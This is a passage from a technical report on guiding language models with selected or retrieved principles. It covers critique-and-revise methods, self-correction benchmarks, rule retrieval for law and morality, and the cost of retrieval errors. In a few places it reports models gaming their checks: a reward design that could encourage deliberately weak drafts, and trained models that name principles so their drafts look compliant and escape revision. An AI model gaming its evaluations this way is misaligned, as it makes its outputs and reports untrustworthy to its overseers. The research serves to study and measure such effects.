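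Zhu and colleagues compared OPAD with ordinary prompting that used the same principles. The first test covered helpfulness and harmlessness. In the second, the principle was to speak as a researcher, a corporate manager, a poet or a talk show host. Llama-3-70B judged 400 pairs of answers for each test, and the pairs not counted in the results below were ties.

| Model | Helpfulness and harmlessness: OPAD wins / loses | Speaking in a role: OPAD wins / loses |
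|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 32.5% / 24.8% | 30.3% / 22.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 43.5% / 27.5% | 56.0% / 7.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 46.8% / 25.3% | 46.5% / 15.3% |
| Vicuna-33B | 35.5% / 27.3% | 39.5% / 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.5% / 16.5% | 35.0% / 15.0% |

OPAD helped most with roles, where success depends largely on style. On helpfulness and harmlessness, its lead with Llama-3.1-8B, the newest model in the table, was only 12 answers out of 400. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small models can't follow a principle well, while large ones follow it without help. All these models are now old, and the results don't show that current ones would benefit.

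Too much amplification also makes answers worse. In the role test, OPAD won 55.5 percent of comparisons and lost 7.3 percent with β = 2, but with the stronger amplification of β = 0.5 it won 39.0 percent and lost 48.8 percent. Zhu and colleagues warn that strict adherence to principles can make answers formulaic. OPAD would also amplify a badly chosen principle as strongly as a good one.

The second run roughly doubles the time per word, from 0.037 to 0.073 seconds with Vicuna. OPAD also needs the probability of every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide this, so OPAD is mainly an option for people who run an open model themselves.

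### In the critique

Reflect applies the principles both before and after the model writes its draft:

1. The model answers with the whole constitution in its prompt.
2. It scores the draft from 1 to 5 on every principle.
3. If any score is below a threshold, which the researchers set at 3, it writes a critique and then a revised answer. Otherwise the user receives the draft.

The model scored its answer about guns 2 for balanced perspectives, 4 for keeping to its role, 3 for clarification and 4 for brevity. The 2 triggered a revision, which keeps the practical advice and adds that some communities see guns as a matter of protection and tradition, while others put safety and stricter rules first. The revised answer still lacks a question about where the user lives, probably because a 3 for clarification meets the threshold. A threshold of 4 would have caught this, but it would also have triggered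 more revisions of answers that were already acceptable.

*Beyond Preferences* uses a narrower critique step to produce training data. The critic is given one principle and lists the changes it requires, and the reviser may use only that critique. This keeps the critique on one principle, but the reviser can easily break a principle it wasn't given. Reflect avoids this by including the whole constitution at every stage, which makes the prompt longer.

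The researchers tested Reflect on 500 requests from each of two collections designed to provoke harmful answers. They wrote a constitution for each collection, the first with twelve principles and the second with ten, and made many of the principles unusual so that ordinary training wouldn't already cover them. For example, one calls for a historical parallel from outside the West, another for gentle humour, and a third for major events in US history. GPT-4.1 scored the answers on each principle, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. In the table, "Before" refers to answers produced with the constitution in the prompt but no critique.

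| Constitution | Model | Average score, before → after | Violations, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve principles | GPT-4.1-mini | 4.55 → 4.65 | 7.7% → 3.5% |
| Twelve principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2.90 → 4.16 | 47.3% → 13.3% |
| Twelve principles | Mistral-7B | 4.59 → 4.63 | 4.0% → 2.9% |
| Ten principles | GPT-4.1-mini | 4.22 → 4.60 | 10.4% → 2.0% |
| Ten principles | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.94 → 4.41 | 16.9% → 6.0% |
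| Ten principles | Mistral-7B | 3.96 → 4.18 | 13.8% → 7.7% |

The violation rates come from checking each answer against every principle. Claude Haiku 3.5 broke an average of 5.7 of the twelve principles per answer before the critique and 1.6 after it. GPT-4.1-mini's violations fell from 463 to 207 over 6,000 checks, although its average score rose by only 0.10. Reflect is therefore more useful for removing occasional failures than for improving a typical answer.

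Most of GPT-4.1-mini's overall improvement came from the prompt. In a separate experiment with the twelve principles, it averaged 1.68 without a constitution. Putting the constitution in the prompt gave 4.55, and adding the critique gave 4.65. The comparison is rough because the 1.68 may come from different test requests. But the prompt accounts for 2.87 of the 2.97 points gained, so a moderate mismatch wouldn't change this conclusion.

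### What the critique costs

The researchers measured the tokens GPT-4.1-mini used per answer and compared Reflect with an adapted version of Self-Refine, an older method that repeatedly criticizes and revises an answer. They also tried a second constitution with only three principles: honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Constitution | Method | Tokens per answer | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
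| Twelve unusual principles | Prompt only | 742 | 7.7% |
| Twelve unusual principles | Reflect | 3,717 | 3.5% |
| Twelve unusual principles | Self-Refine, one round | 7,277 | 1.8% |
| Twelve unusual principles | Self-Refine, all rounds | 20,744 | 1.4% |
| Three familiar principles | Prompt only | 159 | 0.27% |
| Three familiar principles | Reflect | 591 | 0.20% |
| Three familiar principles | Self-Refine, one round | 4,502 | 0.60% |
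| Three familiar principles | Self-Refine, all rounds | 9,267 | 0.53% |

Reflect used five times as many tokens as the prompt alone for the unusual principles and 3.7 times as many for the familiar ones. The researchers call its violation rates comparable to Self-Refine's, but for the unusual principles, one round of Self-Refine left about half as many violations as Reflect and used twice as many tokens.

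The critique prevented almost no violations of the three familiar principles. If this test also used 500 requests, the critique reduced violations from four to three and used about 216,000 extra tokens. With the twelve unusual principles, it used about 5,800 extra tokens for each violation prevented. Self-Refine left more violations of the familiar principles than the prompt alone did, so criticising a good answer can also make it worse.

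An operator can avoid the extra computation on each request by training a model on the revised answers. After training on 1,664 of them, GPT-4.1-mini scored 4.60 without a constitution in its prompt, nearly as high as with the full procedure. But training fixes the principles in the model, so the operator can no longer change them for each request.

The judge considered only the principles, so its scores also don't show when a revision makes an answer less useful to the user. In one example, a student asked for more ways to take notes in lectures. Claude Haiku 3.5's draft explained how to lay out a page for the Cornell method, a system of notes, cues and a summary. The model gave its draft a 2 for prioritising local resources, then cut most of the explanation to make room for tips about campus workshops and tutoring centres. The revision also dropped the draft's only historical reference,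 although another principle called for US history.

### Training a model to revise

Reflect relies on a model's existing skill at criticism. Bell and colleagues designed a method called Reflect-Reasoning to train that skill. In a single response, the trained model writes a draft, assesses it, decides whether to keep or revise it, and, if needed, writes a critique and a new answer.

During training, the model first learns the format from examples in which GPT-4.1 assessed and revised drafts. Reinforcement learning then rewards it when a judge prefers the revision to the draft. This reward alone would encourage the model to write bad drafts that are easy to improve, so the judge also compares each draft with one from the untrained model. For every training request, the program draws 8 to 15 principles at random from a pool of 125, which teaches the model to apply whatever principles it receives.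 This should suit a system that retrieves different principles for each request.

Bell and colleagues trained five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on principles that had not appeared in training. Claude Opus 4.8 judged which answers followed the principles better. Counting a tie as half a win, Reflect-Reasoning won 82.5 to 94.7 percent of comparisons with the prompt alone, and 66.8 to 86.9 percent of comparisons with a version of Reflect that used the untrained model. Human raters also preferred Reflect-Reasoning to that version, in 75 percent of 76 comparisons.

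Training also lowered the violation rate by 1.3 to 8.2 percentage points compared with the prompt alone. The results were weaker in unfamiliar fields. On medical and financial principles, only two of the five models had significantly fewer violations than with the prompt alone. On a set of twelve legal principles, Qwen-3.8-27B won 15.8 percent of comparisons against the prompt alone. Bell and colleagues doubt that their judge is reliable on law, and human raters preferred Reflect-Reasoning's answers there.

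Refusals improved too. One draft simply declined to help promote a separatist cause, while the revision suggested lawful forms of advocacy, such as community forums. Across all tests, the share of refusals that gave neither a reason nor an alternative based on the principles fell from 18.1 to 7.5 percent.

However, the models did not really learn when to revise. They revised between 91 and 100 percent of their drafts, while the untrained models had revised between 21 and 99 percent. The difficulty of the test requests may explain some of this, but the reward also encourages revision. A successful revision earns points and keeping a good draft earns none, so revising has the higher expected reward whenever it is more likely to succeed than fail.

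Reflect-Reasoning's final answers were also about twice as long as Reflect's, which may have led the judge to favor them. When both methods revised and Reflect-Reasoning's answer was no longer than Reflect's, it still won 76 percent of the time with Tulu-3-8B and 73 percent with Mistral-7B, but only 45 percent with Olmo-3-7B. Each figure is based on 62 to 80 comparisons. Reflect-Reasoning used fewer tokens in total than prompted Reflect (2,148 versus 3,487), but it generated more of them, and providers usually charge more for generated tokens than for input tokens.

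A test of social bias exposed a more serious problem. Some of its questions include the fact needed to answer them, and others leave it out, so the right answer is "unknown". The researchers supplied principles against stereotyping, including one to answer "unknown" when the context doesn't settle the question. On questions that included the fact, the untrained model answered 48.8 percent correctly and the trained model only 5.4 percent. The trained model seems to have applied the "unknown" principle even when the context settled the question.

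### Whether self-criticism finds new faults

A model that criticises its own draft has the same knowledge as when it wrote it, so it is unclear why it would notice anything new. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested self-criticism on 1,000 problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passed only if it met all of them.

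Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5 to 31.3 percent over five rounds when asked to improve its answers without seeing the checklist. GPT-5 went from 27.5 to 29.1 percent, and many models got slightly worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8 percent when it saw the checklist but had to find its own failures, and 94.7 percent when it was also told which requirements it had missed. Not knowing the standard was the largest obstacle, and failing to notice where the draft fell short was a smaller one. The checklists may exaggerate the effect of knowing the standard, since researchers based most of them on reference answers and some items could give away part of the answer.

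Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that it also matters whose mistake the model thinks it is reading. Tsui placed the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and defined the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in its own answer) / (share corrected in the user's message)

A model that corrects 80 percent of the user's errors and 28 percent of its own has a blind spot of 65 percent, close to the 64.5 percent average for the 14 open models tested. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3 percent, so the models could often correct their own errors but didn't do so unprompted.

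This is a reason to put the draft into a fresh request, as Reflect does, instead of asking the model to continue from it. Reflect-Reasoning criticises the draft within the same response, where the blind spot should be worst. However, Tsui reduced the blind spot by 76 percent by training on 5,306 examples of models correcting errors.

However, Tsui had planted these errors. When models reviewed their own mistakes, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. Most of these were errors of mathematics or fact, and a model that gets a fact wrong in the draft will often get it wrong again in the critique. Many of Reflect's principles are easier to check, since the text shows whether an answer contains a joke or a historical parallel. The critique step therefore works best for principles whose violation is visible in the draft, and much less well for one such as "be accurate".

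A model's scores for its own drafts can be too harsh or too lenient. *Reflect* reports that models tended to flag violations where the judge found none. It also reports that models trained on revised answers sometimes did worse when they then went through the full procedure. The paper's explanation is that these models had learned to mention the principles by name, so a draft could look compliant and escape revision.

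### Choosing principles for the critique

The RefineBench results suggest that a critique needs criteria that fit the request. Reflect and Reflect-Reasoning supply the whole constitution, so their results don't show what selection would add, but their examples show what can go wrong without it. When a user asks how to cause psychological harm through online trolling, GPT-4.1-mini's draft declines and offers support to victims. The model scores this draft only 1 for humour, and its revision compares a troll to a dinner guest who insists on juggling knives. When a parent asks for help with a child's chore chart, Mistral-7B's revision recommends the Great Depression and the Underground Railroad as lessons in teamwork.

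A retriever that checked whether each principle's condition holds could have left out the humour principle, which applies only where humour is appropriate. The principle on US history has no condition, so someone would first have to write one. Selection would also save tokens, because Reflect puts the constitution in the prompts for drafting, scoring and revision. The saving hardly matters with twelve principles but would with several hundred.

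A system can also choose principles a second time, using the draft answer as the query. Copyright may seem irrelevant to a request for a bedtime song until the draft quotes a famous one. SPRI's second stage, by contrast, criticises the answer against the same principles the model wrote before answering, so it can't correct for any principle the model left out.

Selecting principles is riskier at the critique stage than at earlier ones. If the retriever leaves out a principle that the draft violates, no later check will catch the violation before the user sees the answer. A cautious builder would therefore put only the few best matches in the prompt, score the draft against a wider set, and always include the principles whose violation would do the most harm.

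## How far retrieval quality limits the result

Suppose a user asks a pharmacy's assistant, "Can I crush my mother's tablets into her yoghurt?" The relevant principle is to check whether the tablets are slow-release, because crushing those can release the whole dose at once. The answer can go wrong in three ways. In a library gap, the library has no such principle. In a search failure, the library has it, but the retriever returns advice on meals for older people. In a compliance failure, the model receives the right principle and recommends the yoghurt anyway.

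*Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) put 30 questions to each of three city governments' chatbots, and every question required combining several policies. The chatbots got 44 of the 90 wrong, but an outside tester usually can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether a policy was missing, overlooked by the retriever or ignored by the model. Depending on the cause, someone has to write a principle, improve the retriever, or change the model or its instructions.

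To separate search failures from compliance failures, the tester runs the same questions three times, with no principles (score *B*), with retrieved principles (*R*) and with oracle principles (*O*). Retrieval's share of the available gain works the same way as SPRI's share of the expert gain:

share captured = (*R* − *B*) / (*O* − *B*)

Errors that remain when the model is given the oracle principles come from its failure to follow them or from faulty questions. The difference between *R* and *O* comes from retrieval. Checking the library for the oracle principle shows whether it was missing or the search failed to find it.

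Models can fail to apply even simple rules they have been given. In one case from *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, a model had all the rules of an invented game. A big fox starts with seven ashen frosts. In a celestial garden it starves and loses three forbidden voids, and it loses two frosts for each lost void, so one frost is left. The model applied only the first rule and answered seven. *RuleWeaver* (2026) describes models that picked out the relevant facts but read an exception backwards, an error that could affect any library whose principles contain "unless".

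### Nearly a million rules

*Align on the Fly* (2023) ran the three-way comparison with a library of 957,778 rules, of which 953,747 come from Chinese laws and regulations. The rest are moral rules: 655 from school textbooks, 2,376 from the guidelines of companies and associations, and 1,000 that GPT-4 wrote to explain people's judgments of everyday situations. The paper's method, On-the-fly Preference Optimization (OPO), uses an embedding search to find the rules closest to a question, then adds them to the prompt up to a set length.

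The researchers tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. People had written or labelled three of the sets: 1,706 questions on law, 741 on basic morality and 2,000 on social norms. GPT-4 wrote the other two from rules in the library: 411 questions on law and 264 on professional morality. Only these two sets have oracle rules, which are the rules GPT-4 used to write each question.

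| Model and test | No rules | Retrieved rules | Oracle rules | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, law | 84.4% | 94.7% | 97.8% | 76% |
| Llama 2 7B, law | 60.6% | 63.0% | 64.5% | 63% |
| Average of 15 models, law | 77.3% | 85.6% | 88.0% | 77% |
| GPT-4, professional morality | 96.6% | 97.7% | 99.6% | 38% |
| Average of 15 models, professional morality | 89.2% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 72% |

Averaged over all the models, retrieval captured nearly the same share of the oracle rules' gain on professional morality as on law. GPT-4's 38 percent makes retrieval look much worse on professional morality, but that figure depends on only a few answers. GPT-4 initially got nine questions wrong, of which oracle rules corrected eight and retrieved rules corrected three.

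The two models named in the table failed for different reasons. Without rules, GPT-4 got 64 law questions wrong, and oracle rules removed 55 of these errors. Llama 2 7B got 162 wrong, and oracle rules removed only 16. A perfect retriever would hardly have helped Llama 2 7B, because the model usually couldn't use the right rule even when given it. Oracle rules don't set a strict upper limit on performance. ChatGLM2-6B answered one more law question correctly with retrieved rules than with oracle rules, perhaps because the retrieved text included other useful provisions.

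The gains were smaller and less reliable on the questions from people. GPT-4's score rose from 57.2 to 62.3 percent on law, from 84.6 to 86.4 on basic morality and from 56.1 to 56.6 on social norms. Ten of the 45 scores on these three sets fell with retrieval, compared with none of the 30 on the generated sets. Llama 2 7B and ChatGLM2-6B lost 3.1 and 1.8 points on law. Six models, including ChatGPT, lost between 0.1 and 1.8 points on basic morality. On social norms, Qwen-Chat-7B lost 0.8 points and XuanYuan-70B lost 3.6, but Llama 2 13B gained 11.7.

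The researchers suggest that stronger models make better use of retrieved rules. The results on law fit this, but XuanYuan-70B, one of the strongest models tested, had the largest drop of all. Without oracle rules for these sets, we can't tell how much of the problem came from search. For social norms, the library seems likely to have gaps, since its 1,000 rules explain particular situations and the 2,000 questions are about different ones.

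The generated questions also made retrieval easier than it would be with real requests. GPT-4 was given the rule and similar rules when it wrote each question, so the question and rule probably share much of their vocabulary. A user asking about a tenancy dispute is less likely to use the wording of the law. OPO also searched a separate collection for each test, and for law it first extracted the name of the province and excluded other provinces' local laws. A general assistant would have to work out whether a question was about law or manners. The 76 percent is therefore closer to a best case than to an estimate of ordinary performance.

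Retrieving more text helped only up to a point. XuanYuan-70B scored 84.7 percent on the generated law questions with no rules, 86.6 with a length limit of 200, 94.2 with 1,000 and 93.4 with 2,000. ChatGLM3-6B peaked at 84.2 percent with a limit of 1,000, which is about six legal rules of average length, and fell to 82.7 with 2,000. The declines are only three questions for XuanYuan-70B and six for ChatGLM3-6B, but they suggest that a builder can't make up for a poor ranking by retrieving more.

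### Similar facts and different principles

Embedding search finds texts with similar meaning, which is often the wrong criterion in law and morality. *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a negligence case, concerned a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer with a decomposed snail in it. Butler and Butler (2026) point out in *Legal RAG Bench* that judges around the world cite it for points of law that have nothing to do with snails or ginger beer. A search by facts would find the case for a dispute about a contaminated drink but miss it for most of the disputes in which a lawyer needs it.

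*SG-LegalCite* (Lee, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on 8,523 judgments of Singapore's Supreme Court. A model summarised the facts of each judgment in two or three sentences and extracted the legal principle for which the court cited each earlier case. Eleven retrieval models then had to pick out a cited case from a pool of 1,000, first from the facts alone and then from the facts and the principle.

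SBERT, a general-purpose embedding model, ranked the right case first 4.7 percent of the time when given only the facts. Adding the principle raised this to 12.9 percent. The best model, SaulLM-7B, was trained on legal text and went from 5.9 to 24.4 percent. It placed the right case in its top 20 for 37.5 percent of queries without the principle and 77.2 percent with it.

Retrieval is difficult partly because a judgment cites about twelve cases on average, for different principles, and all these citations share one summary of the facts. A case the court cited on costs may be unrelated to the events in dispute. Choosing principles for an assistant presents the same difficulty, because one request can involve privacy, tone and safety at once.

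The improvement probably overstates what a working system would achieve. The principles came from passages in which judges discussed the cases that the retriever had to find, so some of their wording may have revealed the answer. However, the text around the citation helped SaulLM-7B much less than a principle of the same length, so the principle's benefit doesn't come only from such wording. The task was also easier than searching the full collection, because the other 999 cases in each pool were chosen at random.

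A retriever can also return cases from the wrong jurisdiction. English and Singaporean courts use different tests for negligence, and only Singaporean precedents bind a court in Singapore. A search by facts may return an English case that involves a near-identical accident but applies the wrong test for Singapore. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) describes a similar mistake by a retriever trained on AI policy documents, which returned a bill from West Virginia when asked about Virginia's policies. Another retriever was asked about organisations other than major governmental bodies, and its first three results came from a US presidential order.

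Changing a single letter can change the moral meaning of a sentence. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) changed "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" to "shave him". In another pair, a person always pays off debts before buying things for themselves in the first version, and before buying food for their children in the second. People's average moral rating fell from 2.56 for the first version to −0.32 for the second, while GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81. The paper tested a model's judgment, not a retriever, but an embedding search would have to distinguish the same two nearly identical sentences.

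Search quality still matters a lot for recent models. Butler and Butler wrote 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, avoiding the wording of the passages that answer them. They combined three embedding models with two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the best embedding model, the search found the right passage for 86 percent of questions, and 94 percent of answers were correct. With OpenAI's embedding model, these figures were 52 and 76.5 percent. Switching between the two language models changed correctness by only 1.6 points on average.

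Butler and Butler work for Isaacus, the company that makes the winning embedding model, so an independent replication would be useful. Their results also show that a language model can answer correctly even when the search misses the right passage. With OpenAI's embeddings, the right passage was missing for 48 questions, but the language models got only about 24 wrong. Other passages must have helped, or the models already knew the law.

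### Choosing the context and judging within it

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that separates the two kinds of error. The paper studies models that judge which of two answers is better, which often depends on something the request leaves out. For example, a physics student and a five-year-old who both ask why the sky is blue need different answers.

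Let *D* be how much better one answer really is than the other for this user. Let *M*(*c*) be the model's estimate of that difference when it has the true context *c*, and *M*(*c*′) its estimate when it has guessed the context *c*′. Then

|*D* − *M*(*c*′)| ≤ |*D* − *M*(*c*)| + |*M*(*c*) − *M*(*c*′)|

The term on the left is the total error. The first term on the right is the error in judging, which remains even with the true context. The last term is the effect of choosing the wrong context. Suppose a child asks about the sky, and the simple answer is better by 3 points. The model estimates the difference at 2 when the context correctly describes the user as a child. If the context wrongly describes a physics student, the estimate is −4, which favours the technical answer. The total error is then 7, of which 1 comes from judging and 6 from the wrong context.

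Treating a retrieved principle as the context in the formula shows that some retrieval errors are harmless. When a retriever confuses two principles that lead to the same judgment, *M*(*c*) and *M*(*c*′) are equal, so the mistake doesn't change the answer. The retriever's hit rate still counts that mistake the same as one that reverses the answer. *Co-adaptive Rule Routing and Constraining for Structured Knowledge Retrieval* (2026) found a related mismatch in a system that chooses among rules for searching a database. The rule GPT-5 picked from the descriptions was often not the one that produced the best results, sometimes because an extra condition that looked sensible excluded useful entries.

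The last term is also zero for a model that ignores its context. All of that model's error comes from judging, so better retrieval can't improve it. Pitis and colleagues tested for this with pairs of answers in which the better one depends entirely on the context. Without context, GPT-4 Turbo did no better than chance. It chose correctly 90 percent of the time when the context was an explicit criterion, such as using verified nutritional facts, but only 75 percent when the context described the user's situation and left the criterion implicit. This supports retrieving principles and not just similar past cases, since a principle states the criterion outright.

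Models also don't always follow contexts that go against their usual preferences. When Pitis and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to rate poor responses higher, it still favored the answer people normally preferred in 39 percent of chat comparisons. But training can reduce errors in judging. After training on similar examples, a model with only 7 billion parameters reached 98.5 percent on the explicit criteria and 96.2 percent on the situations.

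### What a wrong principle costs

One of SPRI's tests shows the effect of bad principles. Zhan and colleagues skipped the writing stage and gave each model one randomly drawn principle from the six unrelated seed principles, which covered matters such as business etiquette. On the 30 Reddit posts, alignment with the psychologists' principles was 45.6 percent lower on average than with SPRI's own principles and about 42 percent lower than with a plain prompt.

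Individual models varied widely around the average. GPT-4o-mini's score fell to 2.13 out of 10 and Mixtral's to 2.80, while both Llama models stayed above 6. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral followed the irrelevant principle and the Llama models partly ignored it. If so, models that follow instructions more faithfully need a better retriever.

Irrelevant principles did much less harm in Zhan and colleagues' training experiment. Llama-3-70B wrote the training answers with all six principles in its prompt. In eight of twelve comparisons, smaller models trained on these answers scored higher on TruthfulQA than when trained on answers written without principles. Apparently, a model can treat six assorted principles as general background but takes a single one as an instruction to follow.

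A simple calculation shows how good a retriever has to be. Suppose that a right principle raises the quality of an answer by *g* points and a wrong one lowers it by *h*. If the retriever is right for a share *a* of requests, the average change is

*ag* − (1 − *a*)*h*

This is positive only if

*a* > *h*/(*g* + *h*)

With *g* = 6 and *h* = 10, retrieval breaks even with using no principles when it is right 10/16, or 62.5 percent, of the time. A retriever that is right 60 percent of the time makes answers 0.4 points worse on average, and one that is right 70 percent of the time makes them 1.2 points better. If a fixed default set would already add *d* points, retrieval has to beat that gain, and the threshold becomes (*h* + *d*)/(*g* + *h*), which is 75 percent when *d* = 2.

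SPRI's test scores give rough values for *g* and *h*. In the table, *g* is the gain from the psychologists' principles over a plain prompt, and *h* is the loss from an irrelevant principle.

| Model | *g* | *h* | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 5.77 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.76 | 1.30 | 63% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.23 | 1.03 | 46% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.64 | 4.73 | 88% |

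These thresholds are probably too high for most systems, since even a poor retriever would rarely choose a principle on business etiquette for a message from a distressed person. Its mistakes would look more plausible, but they wouldn't necessarily be less harmful, because they may also be more convincing.

Work on retrieving facts suggests that some wrong passages do more harm than others. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) asked a model to answer from a single passage that didn't contain the answer, or to decline if the answer wasn't there. They rated a passage as more distracting the less likely the model was to decline. When placed next to the right passage, strongly distracting passages lowered the accuracy of seven open models by 6 to 11 points. Weakly distracting ones lowered it by about 5 points at most, and often by less than 2.

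In one of their examples, the question is which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the right passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage mentions the popular belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but describes it as incorrect. Given both passages, a small model, Falcon-3-3B, still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. A principle that mentions a practice in order to forbid it could mislead a weak model in the same way.

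In the break-even formula, each request gets either a right principle or a wrong one. Real systems retrieve several, and a wrong principle retrieved with a right one may cancel only part of the gain. Some requests also need several principles together. *CA-RAG* (2026) notes that obligations in policy documents often depend on evidence spread over several sections, which a search by relevance alone tends to miss. A retriever that finds two of three required conditions would count as mostly successful, but the answer could still break the policy.

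A builder should therefore measure *g* and h on the system's own requests. The tester can measure *g* using oracle principles, and estimate *h* by comparing answers with and without the wrong principles that the retriever returns. Guide-Align's 94.7 percent can't serve as *a*, because it counts any safety guideline as a success.

Comparing requests on which the retriever succeeded with those on which it failed is a poor way to measure the effect of retrieval, since the successes may simply be easier requests. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) makes this point about a model recalling information from its own prompt, a related kind of retrieval. The paper proposes giving a retrieval aid on a random half of the tasks instead. It also shows that better retrieval reduces violations only if the model breaks the policy less often after a successful retrieval than after a failed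 one. Better retrieval therefore wouldn't reduce violations by a model that ignores whichever principle is retrieved.

### Remedies

One remedy for poor matches is to add the principle at issue to the search query. Lee and colleagues tried this for a lawyer who knows only the facts of a case. A model predicted the relevant legal principle from the facts, and the search used both. On 50 test cases, the right citation came first five times with the facts alone, seven times with the predicted principle and 18 times with the true one. The gain of two cases from the predicted principle could easily be luck, but the larger gain from the true one suggests that the hard part is working out which principle is at stake. An assistant could use a model to list the issues that a request raises, then run a separate search for each.

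Another option is reranking, in which a second model reorders the top results. This tends to move relevant passages up, but Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages still near the top after reranking were more distracting than those an ordinary search put there. An irrelevant passage that both the search model and the reranker score highly is more likely to mislead the model that writes the answer. Reranking therefore raises *a* in the formula and may also raise *h*, so a builder should check the final answers as well as the ranking.

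A minimum similarity score, which moral graphs also need, lets a system abstain when no principle fits well. If a minimum score removes half of the wrong results and a tenth of the right ones from the retriever that is right 60 percent of the time, that retriever returns a right principle for 54 percent of requests, a wrong one for 20 percent and nothing for the rest. With *g* = 6 and *h* = 10, the average change rises from −0.4 to 0.54 × 6 − 0.20 × 10 = 1.24 points. When a wrong principle does more harm than a right one does good, it is worth giving up some good matches to avoid bad ones.

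The difficulty is deciding when to abstain. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, including questions the documents couldn't answer. Some systems always correctly declined those questions, while others answered from memory up to 98 percent of the time. About 2 percent of every system's answers were wrong even though the search had returned something. One commercial system also declined unnecessarily at times, since in 11 percent of its refusals it had cited sources that it could have used.

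An assistant that abstains still needs a few broad default principles that do little harm when they don't quite apply, such as admitting uncertainty and referring medical questions to a professional. The pharmacy's assistant would then at least tell the user to check with a pharmacist whether the tablets are safe to crush. Zhan and colleagues' training experiment is somewhat reassuring, because even six badly matched principles did little damage when the model received them together. Default principles also limit the harm if a user deliberately words a request to retrieve a lenient principle.

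If the library is small, the prompt could include every principle by default, but a longer prompt can itself make a model less accurate. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the information a model needed and the question. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite the problem exactly in 970 of 1,000 cases, yet its accuracy was 24.2 percent lower than with the short version. Inserting blank space instead also lowered accuracy. In one example with 25,000 spaces, a model correctly restated all the facts of a simple sum and then concluded that it couldn't solve it.

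The effect varied greatly between models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on a test of general knowledge, while GPT-4o lost only 1.0. Both models are now old, and a handful of retrieved principles is far shorter than this. The finding matters more for long conversations, where a principle inserted at the start may be thousands of words away from the latest request. Du and colleagues had the model recite the relevant information and then answer from a new, shorter prompt, which improved GPT-4o's results on a test of long inputs by up to 4 percent. An assistant could similarly restate the relevant principles just before it answers.

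Training can make a model less sensitive to bad retrieval. Amiraz and colleagues trained two small Llama models on questions paired with highly distracting passages, and half of the questions had no relevant passage. The 3-billion-parameter model then answered 74.5 percent of one set of trivia questions correctly, compared with 67.6 percent after training on ordinary search results. Most of the improvement came on questions where every retrieved passage was irrelevant. The larger model improved less overall and became slightly worse at using a relevant passage on some tests, so this kind of training may also make a model overlook a principle it should follow.

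None of these changes to the search will fix a compliance failure. The model in *PolicyGuard* still misjudged contracts after receiving well-chosen paragraphs, because it had to decide whether vague legal language met the policy's requirements. The paper's solution is to split each policy into small factual conditions, have a model look for evidence of each, and apply fixed logical rules to reach the verdict. This suits a refund policy better than a principle about kindness. For principles that call for judgment, training a model to follow unfamiliar ones, as Bell and colleagues did, is more promising than improving the retriever further.

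## Comparing situated principles with a fixed system prompt

Even an accurate retriever is worth building only if it leads to better answers than a fixed system prompt with good principles. Few published tests show that it does, because most compare situated principles with no principles. In the tests of *Reflect*, putting one fixed list in the prompt produced nearly all of GPT-4.1-mini's improvement. If a retriever had supplied those principles, a comparison with no principles would have shown the same gain, even if selecting them had contributed nothing.

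A fair comparison gives both systems the same model, the same pool of principles and the same amount of compute. Guide-Align outperformed Self-Align, but the two used different models and different principles. Compute matters because many retrievers call a model before the answer begins. If selection takes ten calls, the system with the fixed prompt should also get ten, perhaps for a critique step.

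With the same pool, the fixed prompt can contain every principle or only a short list of the best ones. Both are worth testing, because a short list is often just as good. *C3AI* compared a model trained on 58 principles with one trained on 15 of them. A judge preferred their answers to the original model's in 45.5 and 45.9 percent of comparisons, respectively, so neither list helped and the other 43 principles added nothing. Clifford and colleagues combined votes from principles to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and accuracy hardly improved beyond 20 to 30 principles. On one dataset it fell, because weaker principles outvoted better ones.

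The best fixed list may also depend on the model. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested four constitutions for medical ethics on ten models and found a clear weakness in each constitution. It proposes choosing one constitution per model, using a small sample of test questions. The selection rule picked the best constitution in all six combinations of model and dataset when tested on models that weren't used to design it. Because this choice happens once, before any user sends a request, the result is still a fixed prompt, and a retriever should have to outperform it.

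### One set of principles or several

*Constitutional Experts* (Petridis, Wedin and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that comes close to these conditions. Its method learns principles for sorting texts into two classes, such as hateful and not hateful. A model classifies some training examples, and a second model explains the mistakes and proposes adding, deleting or rewriting a single principle. The program tests the proposals on other examples, keeps the best and repeats the process five times. On hate speech, the method began with the principle "The comment is hateful" and ended with one about hatred towards groups with protected characteristics, such as race or religion.

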